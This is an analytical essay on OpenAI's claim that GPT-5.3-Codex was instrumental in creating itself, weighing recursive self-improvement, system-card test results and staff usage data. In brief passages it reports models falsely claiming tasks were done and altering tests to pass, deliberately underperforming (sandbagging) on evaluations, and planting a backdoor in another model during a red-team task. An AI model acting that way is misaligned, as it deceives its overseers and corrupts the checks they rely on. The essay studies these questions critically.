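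Customers could also try GPT-5.3-Codex themselves. Mowshowitz quotes one user who left it running for more than eight hours and came back to working software. Another found that, like all other models, it would still falsely report that it had finished its work and change tests so that they passed. Both reports fit OpenAI's examples, but the second suggests that somebody at OpenAI had to check much of Codex's work.

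So it seems sensible to believe that the events took place, but to be much less sure about words like "exceptional" and "powerful". Press scepticism was roughly of this kind. In *OpenAI’s Latest AI Was Created Using “Itself,” Company Claims*, Landymore mocks the idea that the singularity had arrived and concludes that the model helped human coders with some of their tasks. He finds this "impressive, maybe", and doesn't deny that it happened.

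### How much does "to some extent" need?

Landymore's more modest version is enough to support Ball's sentence. If Codex found one real bug in the training run that an engineer would otherwise have had to find, automated AI research was happening to some extent. The sentence would be false only if every one of OpenAI's examples were false or irrelevant, which is very hard to believe. Ball could fairly say that his critics are demanding proof of something he never claimed.

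This defence leaves Ball with a weak claim. The same sentence would have been true of older models that wrote code for researchers, so it can't show that anything new had begun in February. It also can't help readers choose between the bearish and bullish cases, because that choice depends on the extent of automation and how fast it was growing, and OpenAI's paragraphs contain no number for either.

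Leaving out the alpha test didn't help either. The choice is understandable in an essay about research, since the two paragraphs Ball picked are the ones about the research team. But their examples, which matter most if true, are also the least detailed.

More seriously, Ball omits a second document that OpenAI published on the day of the release, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In it, the company ruled out that the model had reached the level of a "performant mid-career research engineer", after it scored close to or slightly below its predecessor on two tests of such work. Ball probably knew about the system card, because later in Part II he discusses a public row over OpenAI's safety commitments that grew out of it. The finding doesn't contradict him, since a model can take over parts of an engineer's job without being as good as the engineer. But it puts a rough upper limit on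 "to some extent", and it comes from the same company whose word he asks readers to take.

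## Does a model that helps to build itself count as recursive self-improvement?

OpenAI's account doesn't show recursive self-improvement. People at the company chose the work that Codex did, and a single release can't show whether a model's help makes the next model better at helping. GPT-5.3-Codex probably does qualify in a looser sense of the term, but so did some models from 2025, so it wasn't the first.

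### How much of the research did the model do?

AI can contribute to AI research in three ways. Researchers can do the research themselves and use AI as a tool, for example to find out why a program crashed. They can delegate a whole research task, choosing the question and leaving the AI to plan the study, run it and interpret the results. Or AI can work in a closed loop, in which a model trains a better successor and no person chooses the steps.

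Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected AI to move through something like this sequence. They expected it to help with programming first and then to work more and more independently, until it could make scientific discoveries.

Nearly everything OpenAI described belongs at the start of the sequence.

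| Kind of help | OpenAI's examples | Who directed the work |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Monitoring and debugging the training run; tracking patterns and proposing fixes; building applications to compare models; adapting the harness; tracing rendering and caching faults; building data pipelines and charts; summarising alpha-test data | Staff, who used Codex or worked alongside it |
| Delegated research task | Measuring how much work the model did per turn | A researcher set the question and the model chose the method |
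| Closed loop | None | |
| Operations, not research | Scaling GPU clusters at launch | Unclear |

Some of these placements are guesses, because OpenAI gives little detail about the training run. For instance, Codex may have done all the work on the comparison applications once someone asked for them. But no plausible reading puts any of the examples in the closed loop, because in each case OpenAI mentions a team or person the model was helping.

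### Would the next model help more?

Improvement is recursive when the gains from one round increase the capacity to make gains in the next, which is roughly how *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it. A growing role for AI doesn't by itself make improvement recursive.

Suppose a lab needs 100 days to build each new model without AI, and its current model cuts this to 80. These invented figures show three ways build times could go from there.

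| | First model built with AI's help | Next model | The one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help stays the same | 80 days | 80 days | 80 days |
| Help grows | 80 days | 65 days | 45 days |
| Help fades | 80 days | 88 days | 94 days |

If the AI's help stays the same, the lab produces a quarter more models per year than it would without AI, but it never speeds up again. Only help that keeps growing fits recursive self-improvement. All three labs look identical after the first release, which is the most OpenAI could have shown in February.

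AI could also be giving more help with each new model for other reasons, such as more chips or better ideas from the human staff. To establish recursion, a lab would have to show that AI's help made the new model better at AI research than it would otherwise have been. GPT-5.3-Codex's higher score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 can't establish this, because Codex's own work may have contributed little to the increase.

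AI self-improvement can be recursive even if people stay involved. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback mathematically, using the gain in research productivity from better AI, the delay before that gain arrives, and operational closure, which is roughly how well the AI's contributions make it into successor systems. Closure can be high even if people check everything, as long as they check efficiently, and it can be low for a very independent agent if its output fails evaluation or never reaches the next model.

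In OpenAI's examples, the model did the alpha-test study largely by itself, but OpenAI doesn't mention any change to training that followed from it. A bug fix in the training run may have needed far more supervision but done more for the finished model. Even the caching fix could feed back a little, since a lab short of chips can run more copies of a model that needs less compute.

The looser sense of the term covers this kind of human-led feedback. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that existing AI tools would help people create better AI systems. He granted that this was not the same as an AI updating its own code autonomously, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly judges that weak loops involving people are "arguably already at play", but warns that they may fizzle out. GPT-5.3-Codex counts as recursive self-improvement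 in this looser sense, though it is at most somewhat more advanced than the early form Altman described. It doesn't meet Anthropic's standard, which requires full autonomy.

### Shumer's compounding loop

Matt Shumer, who runs a start-up that makes AI autocomplete tools, wrote the most widely read interpretation of OpenAI's announcement, an essay that had 83 million views according to Turing Post. In *Something Big Is Happening* (Shumer, 2026), he quotes OpenAI's sentence about the model being instrumental in creating itself, tells readers to read it again, and adds, "The AI helped build itself." He describes a loop in which each generation of AI is smarter than the last and builds the next one faster. He writes that the people building AI believe this process has already started.

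Shumer has a sensible reason to expect a loop. In a passage quoted in mickmel's *AI is improving itself*, he says the labs made AI good at programming first because building AI takes a lot of code. But the loop compounds only if AI helps build the next model, that help makes the model smarter, and the smarter model then helps more. OpenAI's sentence supports only the first of these conditions.

Shumer otherwise relies on Amodei, quoting him as saying that the feedback loop is "gathering steam month by month". This supports the claim that AI is helping more over time, though it is one chief executive's impression of his own company. Amodei also says that AI may be one or two years away from building its next generation autonomously, so by his account the loop is not yet closed.

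Shumer attributes OpenAI's sentence to "the technical documentation", but it comes from the product announcement. Some of his readers went further. TechRadar's *I tried to tell you about living in AI Time* concludes from the essay that Codex "was written, in part, by Codex", and pictures a robot building its own legs, whereas the sentence Shumer quoted mentions debugging, deployment and test results. The shortened version of the essay that Fortune published on 11 February, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), omits the passage.

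### Who chooses the goal and checks the result?

Landymore writes in Futurism that this was "not quite" recursive self-improvement. He points out that OpenAI restates its claim much more mildly, saying that Codex helped to "accelerate its own development".

This is a fair reading of the announcement. But Landymore compares the model with machines that continually rewrite their own code until they become superior beings, and almost anything would fall short of that. A lab could have a powerful feedback loop without any AI rewriting itself.

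Zitong Yang, a computer scientist, gives more specific reasons for doubt. He finished a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford in March 2026 and was about to join OpenAI when he spoke to Der Spiegel in June. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports two arguments from him:

- People still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. A truly self-improving system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks for itself.
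- AI is not good enough at judging its own results. If it can't tell whether a change was an improvement, the process may stop after a single loop.

Yang considers verification the real gap. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, similarly concludes that every kind of self-improvement depends on a reliable signal of what counts as better. Such a signal is easy to get when testing whether a program runs faster, but much harder to get when judging whether a research direction is worth six months of computing power.

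Anthropic's most impressive example fits Yang's account surprisingly well. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, the two things Yang says AI can't yet supply, so this was still delegated research, though far more ambitious than counting phrases in OpenAI's session logs. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

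There is some evidence that models are getting better at choosing what to do. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Using Claude as the judge also raises Yang's concern about AI assessing AI.

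### Training a successor from start to finish

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set a clearer threshold in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. He looks for a model that trains its successor "end to end". He didn't expect this to happen in 2026, but he thought a demonstration with a model well behind the frontier was possible within a year or two. He gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement.

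On this view GPT-5.3-Codex clearly hadn't done it. But Clark thinks AI can already automate most and perhaps all of AI engineering, and is unsure only about research. He also thinks the missing creativity may not matter much, because the field mostly advances by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If he is right, Yang's objection about goals is weaker, since the next goal is often obvious, but the objection about verification remains.

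Clark cites a test that comes fairly close to his mark. In PostTrainBench, an agent takes a small pretrained language model and trains it further to raise its score on a particular benchmark. The human standard is the finished version of the same model, produced by researchers at the lab that made it. By April the best agents scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the humans. One of the top agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, released on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. So agents of that generation scored about half as high as the professionals, even with small models and with people choosing both the model and the benchmark.

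Jeff Clune is much less confident than Clark, even though he co-founded a start-up to build self-improving AI and so has reason to be optimistic. He told Der Spiegel in July that he saw a chance of about 10% within two years and 50% within five. The two may differ partly because they have different achievements in mind.

### Where does Ball stand?

Ball's claim about the present, that labs have automated some of their research, is much more modest than Shumer's. It is true even if researchers only use AI as a tool. Part I uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only in its title, and its subtitle is "Thoughts on the automation of AI research". The body of Part II uses the phrase once, where Ball notes that no specific law limits what labs may do with the resulting systems.

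Ball describes agents that build the next versions of themselves as a milestone on the labs' roadmaps. The title is still unfortunate, because readers who see it above OpenAI's paragraphs could easily take those paragraphs as his example of recursive self-improvement.

Ball might object that there are no clear boundaries between the three kinds of help. He expects automation to arrive without any "recognizably discrete event". A researcher at a frontier lab told Field and colleagues much the same, and criticised the "all or nothing view" of a gradual process. They are probably right, but a gradual change is harder than a sudden one to recognise from a single announcement.

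### What 25 researchers would count as evidence

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, about five months before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven interviewees brought up limits on computing power, and five mentioned data.

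Most interviewees at frontier labs saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. To explain the difference, lab researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail first-hand, and one academic admitted that scepticism is "a cultural thing in academia". More sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs have to impress investors. The interviews can't settle who is right, or even how common each view is, because the authors didn't choose people at random and only 25 of the 182 they invited took part.

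The researchers also disagreed about what would change their minds. One lab researcher was watching for AI that could complete 40-hour tasks. A professor wanted to see 10,000 lines of code without an error, and a doctoral student wanted a new training idea that held up in a model of about 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a non-profit suggested an AI that trains a 7-billion-parameter model with almost no human help, even if not reliably. Another, at a large technology company, would look at whether models could judge research ideas in fields they hadn't trained on.

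These are good tests for GPT-5.3-Codex because nobody chose them with the model in mind. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report that it passed any of them. As for the 40 hours, Clark gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12. (METR is a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need, with a 50% chance of success.)

Whether GPT-5.3-Codex counts as automating research depends partly on the definition. Field and colleagues told interviewees that automated research meant AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which GPT-5.3-Codex could do if OpenAI's account is even roughly true. They chose this wording over a stricter definition from another researcher, Eth, which requires AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading lab, a standard GPT-5.3-Codex was nowhere near meeting.

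## What did OpenAI's own tests of the model show?

OpenAI's tests gave no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at AI research than the model before it. The company reported the results in the system card and concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach High capability in AI self-improvement.

High is the threshold below Critical in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. For self-improvement, OpenAI defines High as the level of a performant mid-career research engineer, and it was confident that the model fell short. For cybersecurity, it treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that level out, so it evidently had less doubt about self-improvement.

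The evidence came from two tests, Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, both of which OpenAI built from its own past work.

### Reproducing the staff's code changes

A monorepo is a single large repository that holds the code for many projects. Engineers change it through pull requests, which are proposed edits that colleagues review before merging. In Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI resets the code to how it was before a pull request and gives the agent a written description of the change needed. The agent edits the files using a command line and Python. OpenAI then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, and the attempt succeeds only if the new code passes all of them. Hiding the tests makes it harder for the agent to write code that passes them without making the requested change.

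GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking. This fits its tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro, a public test of much the same skill.

Before the agent starts, someone has already decided that the change is worth making, described it and written tests for it. That is much of an engineer's work, so a model could do very well on Monorepo-Bench and still be far from replacing an engineer.

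GPT-5.3-Codex may have done quite well on Monorepo-Bench. OpenAI dropped the test in July 2026 because it was becoming saturated, meaning that models were getting so much of it right that their scores hardly distinguished them. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, the two main models released in between, had each scored only slightly higher than the models OpenAI compared them with. If scores rose that slowly and were near the maximum by July, GPT-5.3-Codex was probably not far from the maximum in February. That would have left it little room to beat its predecessor, however much better it was.

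### Twenty problems that had held up OpenAI

OpenAI-Proof Q&A is much harder. It consists of 20 problems from OpenAI's own research and engineering, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs or launches. The problems are called "OpenAI-proof" because each took a team at the company more than a day to solve.

The model gets the code and files from the original work, such as logs and experiment data, and has to explain what went wrong. For example, a new version of a model might have scored worse than expected, or a measurement during training might have looked strange. The cause could be one subtle mistake in the code.

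In February OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex's score as slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex's. Later system cards list the scores as 8.33% for GPT-5.2-Codex (in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card) and 5.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex (in the GPT-5.5 card).

Each of the 20 problems is worth 5 percentage points, so the gap of 2.5 points is half a problem. GPT-5.2-Codex solved about 1.7 problems and GPT-5.3-Codex about 1.2. These fractions presumably come from averaging several attempts. Six attempts at each problem would fit both scores, with 10 correct answers out of 120 for the older model and 7 out of 120 for the newer one.

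A difference of three answers is well within the range of chance. If two equally good models each made 120 independent attempts and got about 7% of them right, they would finish at least three answers apart about half the time. This is only a rough guide, because attempts at the same problem aren't really independent. The drop is therefore no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had become worse at diagnosing problems.

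The low level of both scores is more informative. But when OpenAI retired the test in July, it said that some of the problems had turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions, without saying how many. If 10 of the 20 were unsolvable, GPT-5.3-Codex solved about 12% of the rest, and if 15 were, about 23%. Even on that second, very generous assumption, the model failed more than three-quarters of the time on solvable problems.

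A single mid-career engineer would presumably also fail some of the OpenAI-Proof Q&A problems, since each had occupied a team for more than a day. So a low score on the test doesn't by itself prove that a model falls short of High. OpenAI also based its conclusion on a comparison with GPT-5.2-Codex. It had already ruled out High for that model, and GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well on both tests.

### The tests that were missing

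OpenAI had used four tests to rule out High for GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025. OpenAI tested that model on reproducing pull requests and on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, but also on two benchmarks that come closer to a whole research project:

- PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate published AI research from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments. OpenAI used ten papers, and GPT-5.2-Codex set a record among its models.
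- MLE-Bench, in which an agent designs, builds and trains machine-learning models for 30 past competitions on the website Kaggle. GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Neither appears in the assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI included MLE-Bench again in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where it attributes GPT-5.3-Codex's missing score to infrastructure problems. The omissions in February may have had a similarly mundane reason. Still, OpenAI tested the model's research ability less thoroughly than its predecessor's while making its boldest claim about a model's part in research.

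Another result in the February card shows a clear improvement at machine-learning work. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, told GPT-5.3-Codex to corrupt another AI model through further training, for instance by planting a hidden backdoor. Its best score in ten attempts averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and it beat human experts. These tasks were short and had a definite goal, which makes them very different from finding out why a huge training run has gone wrong. But they required real engineering skill, and OpenAI didn't list these results among the evidence for its self-improvement rating.

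### Does the lower score need explaining?

In his review of GPT-5.3-Codex, Zvi Mowshowitz took it as clear that the model was substantially better than GPT-5.2-Codex. He thought its failure to score higher therefore raised the question of sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. He wanted OpenAI to look closely at the problems that the older model had solved and the newer one had not, especially on OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

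Apollo did see the model occasionally underperform on purpose, but on other question sets, in subjects such as biology and chemistry. Chance is enough to explain a gap of half a problem, and Mowshowitz probably makes too much of it. It is more puzzling that the model did no better on either test when it had improved so much on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The design of the tests may explain this. If Monorepo-Bench was too easy to separate the two models and OpenAI-Proof Q&A was too hard, a moderate improvement would hardly have shown up on either.

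His suggestion is still good because it would take little work. Only a few problems could be involved, and someone who spent a day reading the model's attempts could probably tell whether it had tried and failed, run out of time or stopped suspiciously early.

### How can a model fail these tests and still be useful?

Research engineers spend much of their time on easier problems than those in OpenAI-Proof Q&A. OpenAI later built a test from 41 bugs in its internal experiments that had taken experienced researchers between hours and days to fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on this test, which wasn't a significant improvement on GPT-5.4 Thinking. On OpenAI-Proof Q&A, GPT-5.5 scored no higher than GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 5.8%. So GPT-5.5 can fix about half of a lab's ordinary research bugs but almost none of its hardest ones. GPT-5.3-Codex was a slightly older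 model, but it was probably in a similar position.

OpenAI also estimated how long each of the 41 bugs would have taken a researcher. For this analysis, it counted any help that would have got the researcher moving again as a success, even a partial explanation. The model was less reliable on bugs that would have taken longer. An engineer who hands over only the quicker bugs can still save a lot of time, even if the model couldn't do the whole job.

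The choice of tasks is the biggest difference between using a model and testing it. OpenAI's staff could give Codex the work it was good at, since they would soon have learned what that was. OpenAI-Proof Q&A has the opposite bias, because it includes only problems that the staff couldn't solve within a day.

By a rough calculation, the model would help little with problems that hard. Suppose a team had tried GPT-5.3-Codex on all 20 as they came up, and that each correct diagnosis saved eight hours. The team would have saved a little over nine hours but had about 19 wrong diagnoses to check. If each took more than half an hour to check, the team would have lost time overall. On easier bugs, where the model is right half the time, the team would save time as long as checking a wrong diagnosis took less time than a correct one saved.

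Neither test measures what a researcher and the model can do together. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the model works alone, and each attempt is scored separately. Outside the test, a researcher can tell it which file to look at, or reject its first theory and ask for another. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3-Codex partly by saying that users could steer it while it worked, "much like a colleague".

### Does the rating contradict Ball?

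A rating below High would not contradict Ball, who claimed only that AI was doing some of the research. Mowshowitz stresses how high the threshold is. He thinks a lab that could fully duplicate a mid-career research engineer would be very close to runaway progress, with little time between High and Critical. If he is right, a lab could automate much of its work before any model reached High, and outsiders could learn little from the rating about how much it had automated.

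The rating does more to weaken the announcement. OpenAI's first example in the announcement was that Codex helped debug the training run. OpenAI-Proof Q&A includes problems of this type, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved about one in 17. So the bugs Codex found in its own training were probably easier, or the researchers did part of the diagnosis. Such help could still be valuable, since easy bugs also waste computing power until somebody notices them. But the model is unlikely to have fixed training problems that had baffled OpenAI's engineers.

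The tests also don't explain why GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's *first* model to be "instrumental in creating itself", since GPT-5.2-Codex did just as well on both. Perhaps the tests were not sensitive enough to detect the improvement that mattered. Or the staff may have changed more than the model, as they got used to handing work to Codex over the previous months.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to exaggerate the model's abilities, but in the system card it had a reason to understate them, because a High rating would have meant additional safeguards. These incentives are a reason to discount both documents a little. The two accounts are still compatible, since both would fit a model that is very useful to engineers but nowhere near able to replace one.

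### How has OpenAI rated its models since?

Later models also stayed below High for most of 2026.

| Model | OpenAI's assessment of AI self-improvement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Below High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Below High |
| GPT-5.5 | Apparently below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Below the indicative threshold for High on research debugging |
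| GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High |

The entry for GPT-5.5 says "apparently" because the paragraph that should give its rating says that GPT-5.4 Thinking did not meet the threshold. OpenAI seems to have copied the text from the earlier card without changing the name. The mistake is small, but it may be a sign that OpenAI did not deliberate long over the decision.

In July, with GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced both of the tests it had used for GPT-5.3-Codex. It kept the set of 41 research bugs and added longer tasks that resemble actual development work. In one of them, the agent gets a single chip and has to make the training of a small language model as fast as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that it eliminates:

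score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model in a little over a quarter of the original time. Another task is a version of PostTrainBench that gives the agent five hours instead of ten. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5 at this but often relied on a narrow set of strategies. METR also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. The versions of Sol and Luna that OpenAI released in August remained below High as well.

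GPT-6 Astra came much closer in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05% on the research bugs, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was still below the indicative threshold for High. The card also cautions that doing well with a small training setup does not show that a model can design and operate frontier training runs. If that caution applies to GPT-6 Astra, it applies even more to a model from February. These later results support the original rating better than the February tests did, because much stronger models fell short on a better set of tests.

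OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its model for the hardest projects, on 17 November, together with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below that level. By OpenAI's definition of High, it had a model equivalent to a competent research engineer a little over nine months after GPT-5.3-Codex. That is within the year in which Ball expected automation to grow considerably. It is too early to tell whether Mowshowitz was right that Critical would soon follow.

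## Did researchers' jobs change within two months?

The jobs of some researchers and many engineers probably changed within two months. But the typical OpenAI researcher made little use of coding agents in February 2026, and most of the increase in use came later in the year.

In the passage Ball quoted, OpenAI said that many of its researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from what they had been two months before. The company didn't say how many, or how it had asked them. "Many" can be far fewer than "most", such as a hundred people in an organisation of 1,000.

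The two months before the release began in early December 2025. OpenAI's staff got better tools that month, GPT-5.2 and then GPT-5.2-Codex, which could have changed their jobs. The company has since published figures on how much its engineers and researchers used these tools, and usage differed a lot between the two groups.

### The engineers

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) says that the average engineer at the company had moved most of their use of its products to Codex by December 2025. In August, the average employee still produced less than a tenth of their tokens with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT. OpenAI staff and two academics paid by the company wrote the underlying study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). It found that Codex's share for the average engineer had passed 90% by March.

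The engineers were therefore in the middle of switching from a chatbot to an agent during those two months. The agent runs the code itself, so the engineer mostly reviews the result.

The shares are easy to misread because an agent writes far more text per request than a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot's answer takes 500 tokens and an agent's task takes 20,000. An engineer who asks the chatbot 20 questions a day would reach a Codex share of one half by giving the agent one task every two days. "Most usage" in December could therefore have meant very little delegation.

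For the same reason, the later rise was bigger than it looks. An engineer who still asks the chatbot 20 questions a day would need four or five agent tasks a day to reach a 90% share, about nine times as many as for a 50% share. Part of the rise could have come from engineers asking the chatbot less, and the rise took up to three months instead of two. Still, an engineer who went through most of that change over the winter could reasonably call the job fundamentally different.

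### The median researcher

Researchers' use of coding agents grew later. OpenAI says in its September report that the median researcher by usage was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of the year. The company valued each researcher's daily use at the list prices an outside customer would pay. Its chart shows the median close to zero through February. Tunguz, an investor who blogs about technology, puts the median at $14 a day in late March. The October figure comes from OpenAI's next report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

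| 2026 | Median researcher's agent use per day, at list prices |
|---|---|
| February | Near zero |
| Late March | $14 |
| April | About $50 |
| June | About $150 |
| Mid-August | Over $600 |
| October | $2,400 |

The values look "near zero" partly because the chart's vertical axis goes up to $700. On that scale, nobody could see a fivefold rise from $2 to $10.

The June study measures the output tokens that staff generated with ChatGPT and Codex together. The median in research was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, and the median in engineering was 27 times higher. If researchers' tokens and dollars rose roughly in step, the June figure of $150 a day implies a little under $3 a day in November. The late March figure of $14 would then be about five times the November level. If that growth was steady, the daily figure would have doubled every two months, going from about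 $4 for the median researcher in early December to about $8 in early February.

This estimate is rough because models differ in price and the two sources define researchers differently. The September report includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure, some of whom may have had little use for a coding agent. Still, only a very large error would put most of the 56-fold rise before the announcement. The median rose about elevenfold from late March to June alone.

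OpenAI's later data don't show that the typical researcher's job changed within two months. The September report says that researchers' daily work changed substantially "over the course of this year", a slower and later change than the one described in the announcement.

### Could the statement still be true?

The statement could be true of the heaviest users. In mid-August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, while the median researcher used a little over $600. In October the figures were $23,000 and $2,400. The ratio was roughly ten to one both times. If it was similar in early February, the top tenth of researchers were already using around $80 a day or more, a level the median researcher reached between April and June.

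A tenth of the research organisation might be enough to count as "many". Karel D'Oosterlinck, the OpenAI researcher who let Codex choose many of the settings for one-off experiments, was probably one of them. Enthusiasts like him are also the most likely to tell colleagues that their job has changed, so whoever wrote the announcement could easily have heard from many of them and few others.

Spending is also a poor measure of how a job feels. For a few dollars, an agent might find a bug that would have taken up a researcher's afternoon, while one that runs all night might produce something nobody reads. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, so they don't have to decide whether a day of agent use is worth $600.

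Prices also complicate the comparison over time. Willison guesses that the steep climb from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributes some growth in spending to more expensive models and to changes in how models and harnesses behave. A researcher who made the same requests in June and August could therefore have appeared to use agents much more in August.

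A drop in requests for human help is more telling. According to OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. Researchers probably spend less time waiting for a colleague to reply, and support staff have lost part of their old job. But OpenAI dates these changes only to 2026, so this evidence can't confirm that much had changed by 5 February.

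The simplest way to check a statement about how people describe their jobs is to ask them. OpenAI surveyed 101 people later in the year, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, so respondents may have offered more than they would in a real trade. But even a survey this small, taken in February and split between engineers and researchers, would have been much more informative than the word "many".

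The statement could still be true, but it is weak support for Ball's forecast because readers could take it as evidence that the work of most OpenAI researchers had already changed.

### Did the automation grow as Ball expected?

Ball's forecast proved much more accurate than the evidence he quoted for it. In February he expected the scale of automation to grow considerably within a year, and by October it had. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day for October. More than two-thirds of researchers then averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. By then, OpenAI could safely have said that the typical researcher's job had changed.

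Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate depends partly on Claude's own ratings, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate, but a rise this large is probably real. Ball had just written that the labs "have begun automating large fractions" of their research, and the February figure casts some doubt on that claim, although he could answer that AI can do much of the work without leading it.

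"Considerably" is an easy standard to meet. Ball's forecast that the labs' effective workforces would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then hundreds of thousands, within a year or two is a harder one. Applying OpenAI's ratios to a hypothetical lab with 2,000 research staff gives workforces to compare with that forecast. If agents run *r* workdays for each human workday, people and agents together work as many hours as 2,000 × (1 + *r*) people.

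| | Agent-workdays per human workday | Equivalent workforce, counted in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2026 | Under 1 | Under 4,000 |
| Mid-August | 3.1 | 8,200 |
| October | 5.7 | 13,400 |
| Needed for 100,000 workers | 49 | 100,000 |

Counting only hours, a lab of this size would have reached the low end of Ball's tens of thousands by October. The ratio rose by about 84% in the two months from mid-August. If it kept growing at that pace, it would reach 49 in about May 2027, well within the time Ball allowed. Two measurements are a weak basis for this projection, especially since OpenAI may have calculated them differently. The lab would also need enough chips to run all those agents.

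### Why runtime is not labour

The larger problem is that an hour of an agent's runtime is not equivalent to an hour of work. Johnston and colleagues add up the time an agent is active on each request, including gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses. An agent that starts a test and waits 25 minutes for the result adds 25 minutes, though an employee's working hours would also include that wait. The count also includes each agent's full time when several run at once, so a researcher who gives three agents the same problem and keeps the best answer gets one result for three agents' time.

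Runtime can also understate how much work an agent does. An agent might need ten minutes for something that takes a person a day. If a new model does the same job in half the time, runtime falls by half even though the lab gets the same work done, so a much better agent could lower the ratio.

The 3.1 is also a total for the whole organisation, and a few people account for much of such totals. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Johnston and colleagues found that employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

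Some coverage confused hours with results. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day the human researchers worked. OpenAI had reported only how long the agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly notes that the company hadn't shown that 3.1 times the runtime gives 3.1 times the scientific output.

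To correct for wasted effort, Tunguz notes that agents often needed human help, assumes that half of their additional hours yield nothing, and estimates about twice the finished work. But the figure he relies on covers only tasks that succeeded. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If a researcher answers one question and gets back most of a day's work, the agent's hours were hardly wasted. Tunguz also leaves out the tasks that failed completely. His estimate could therefore be too low or too high.

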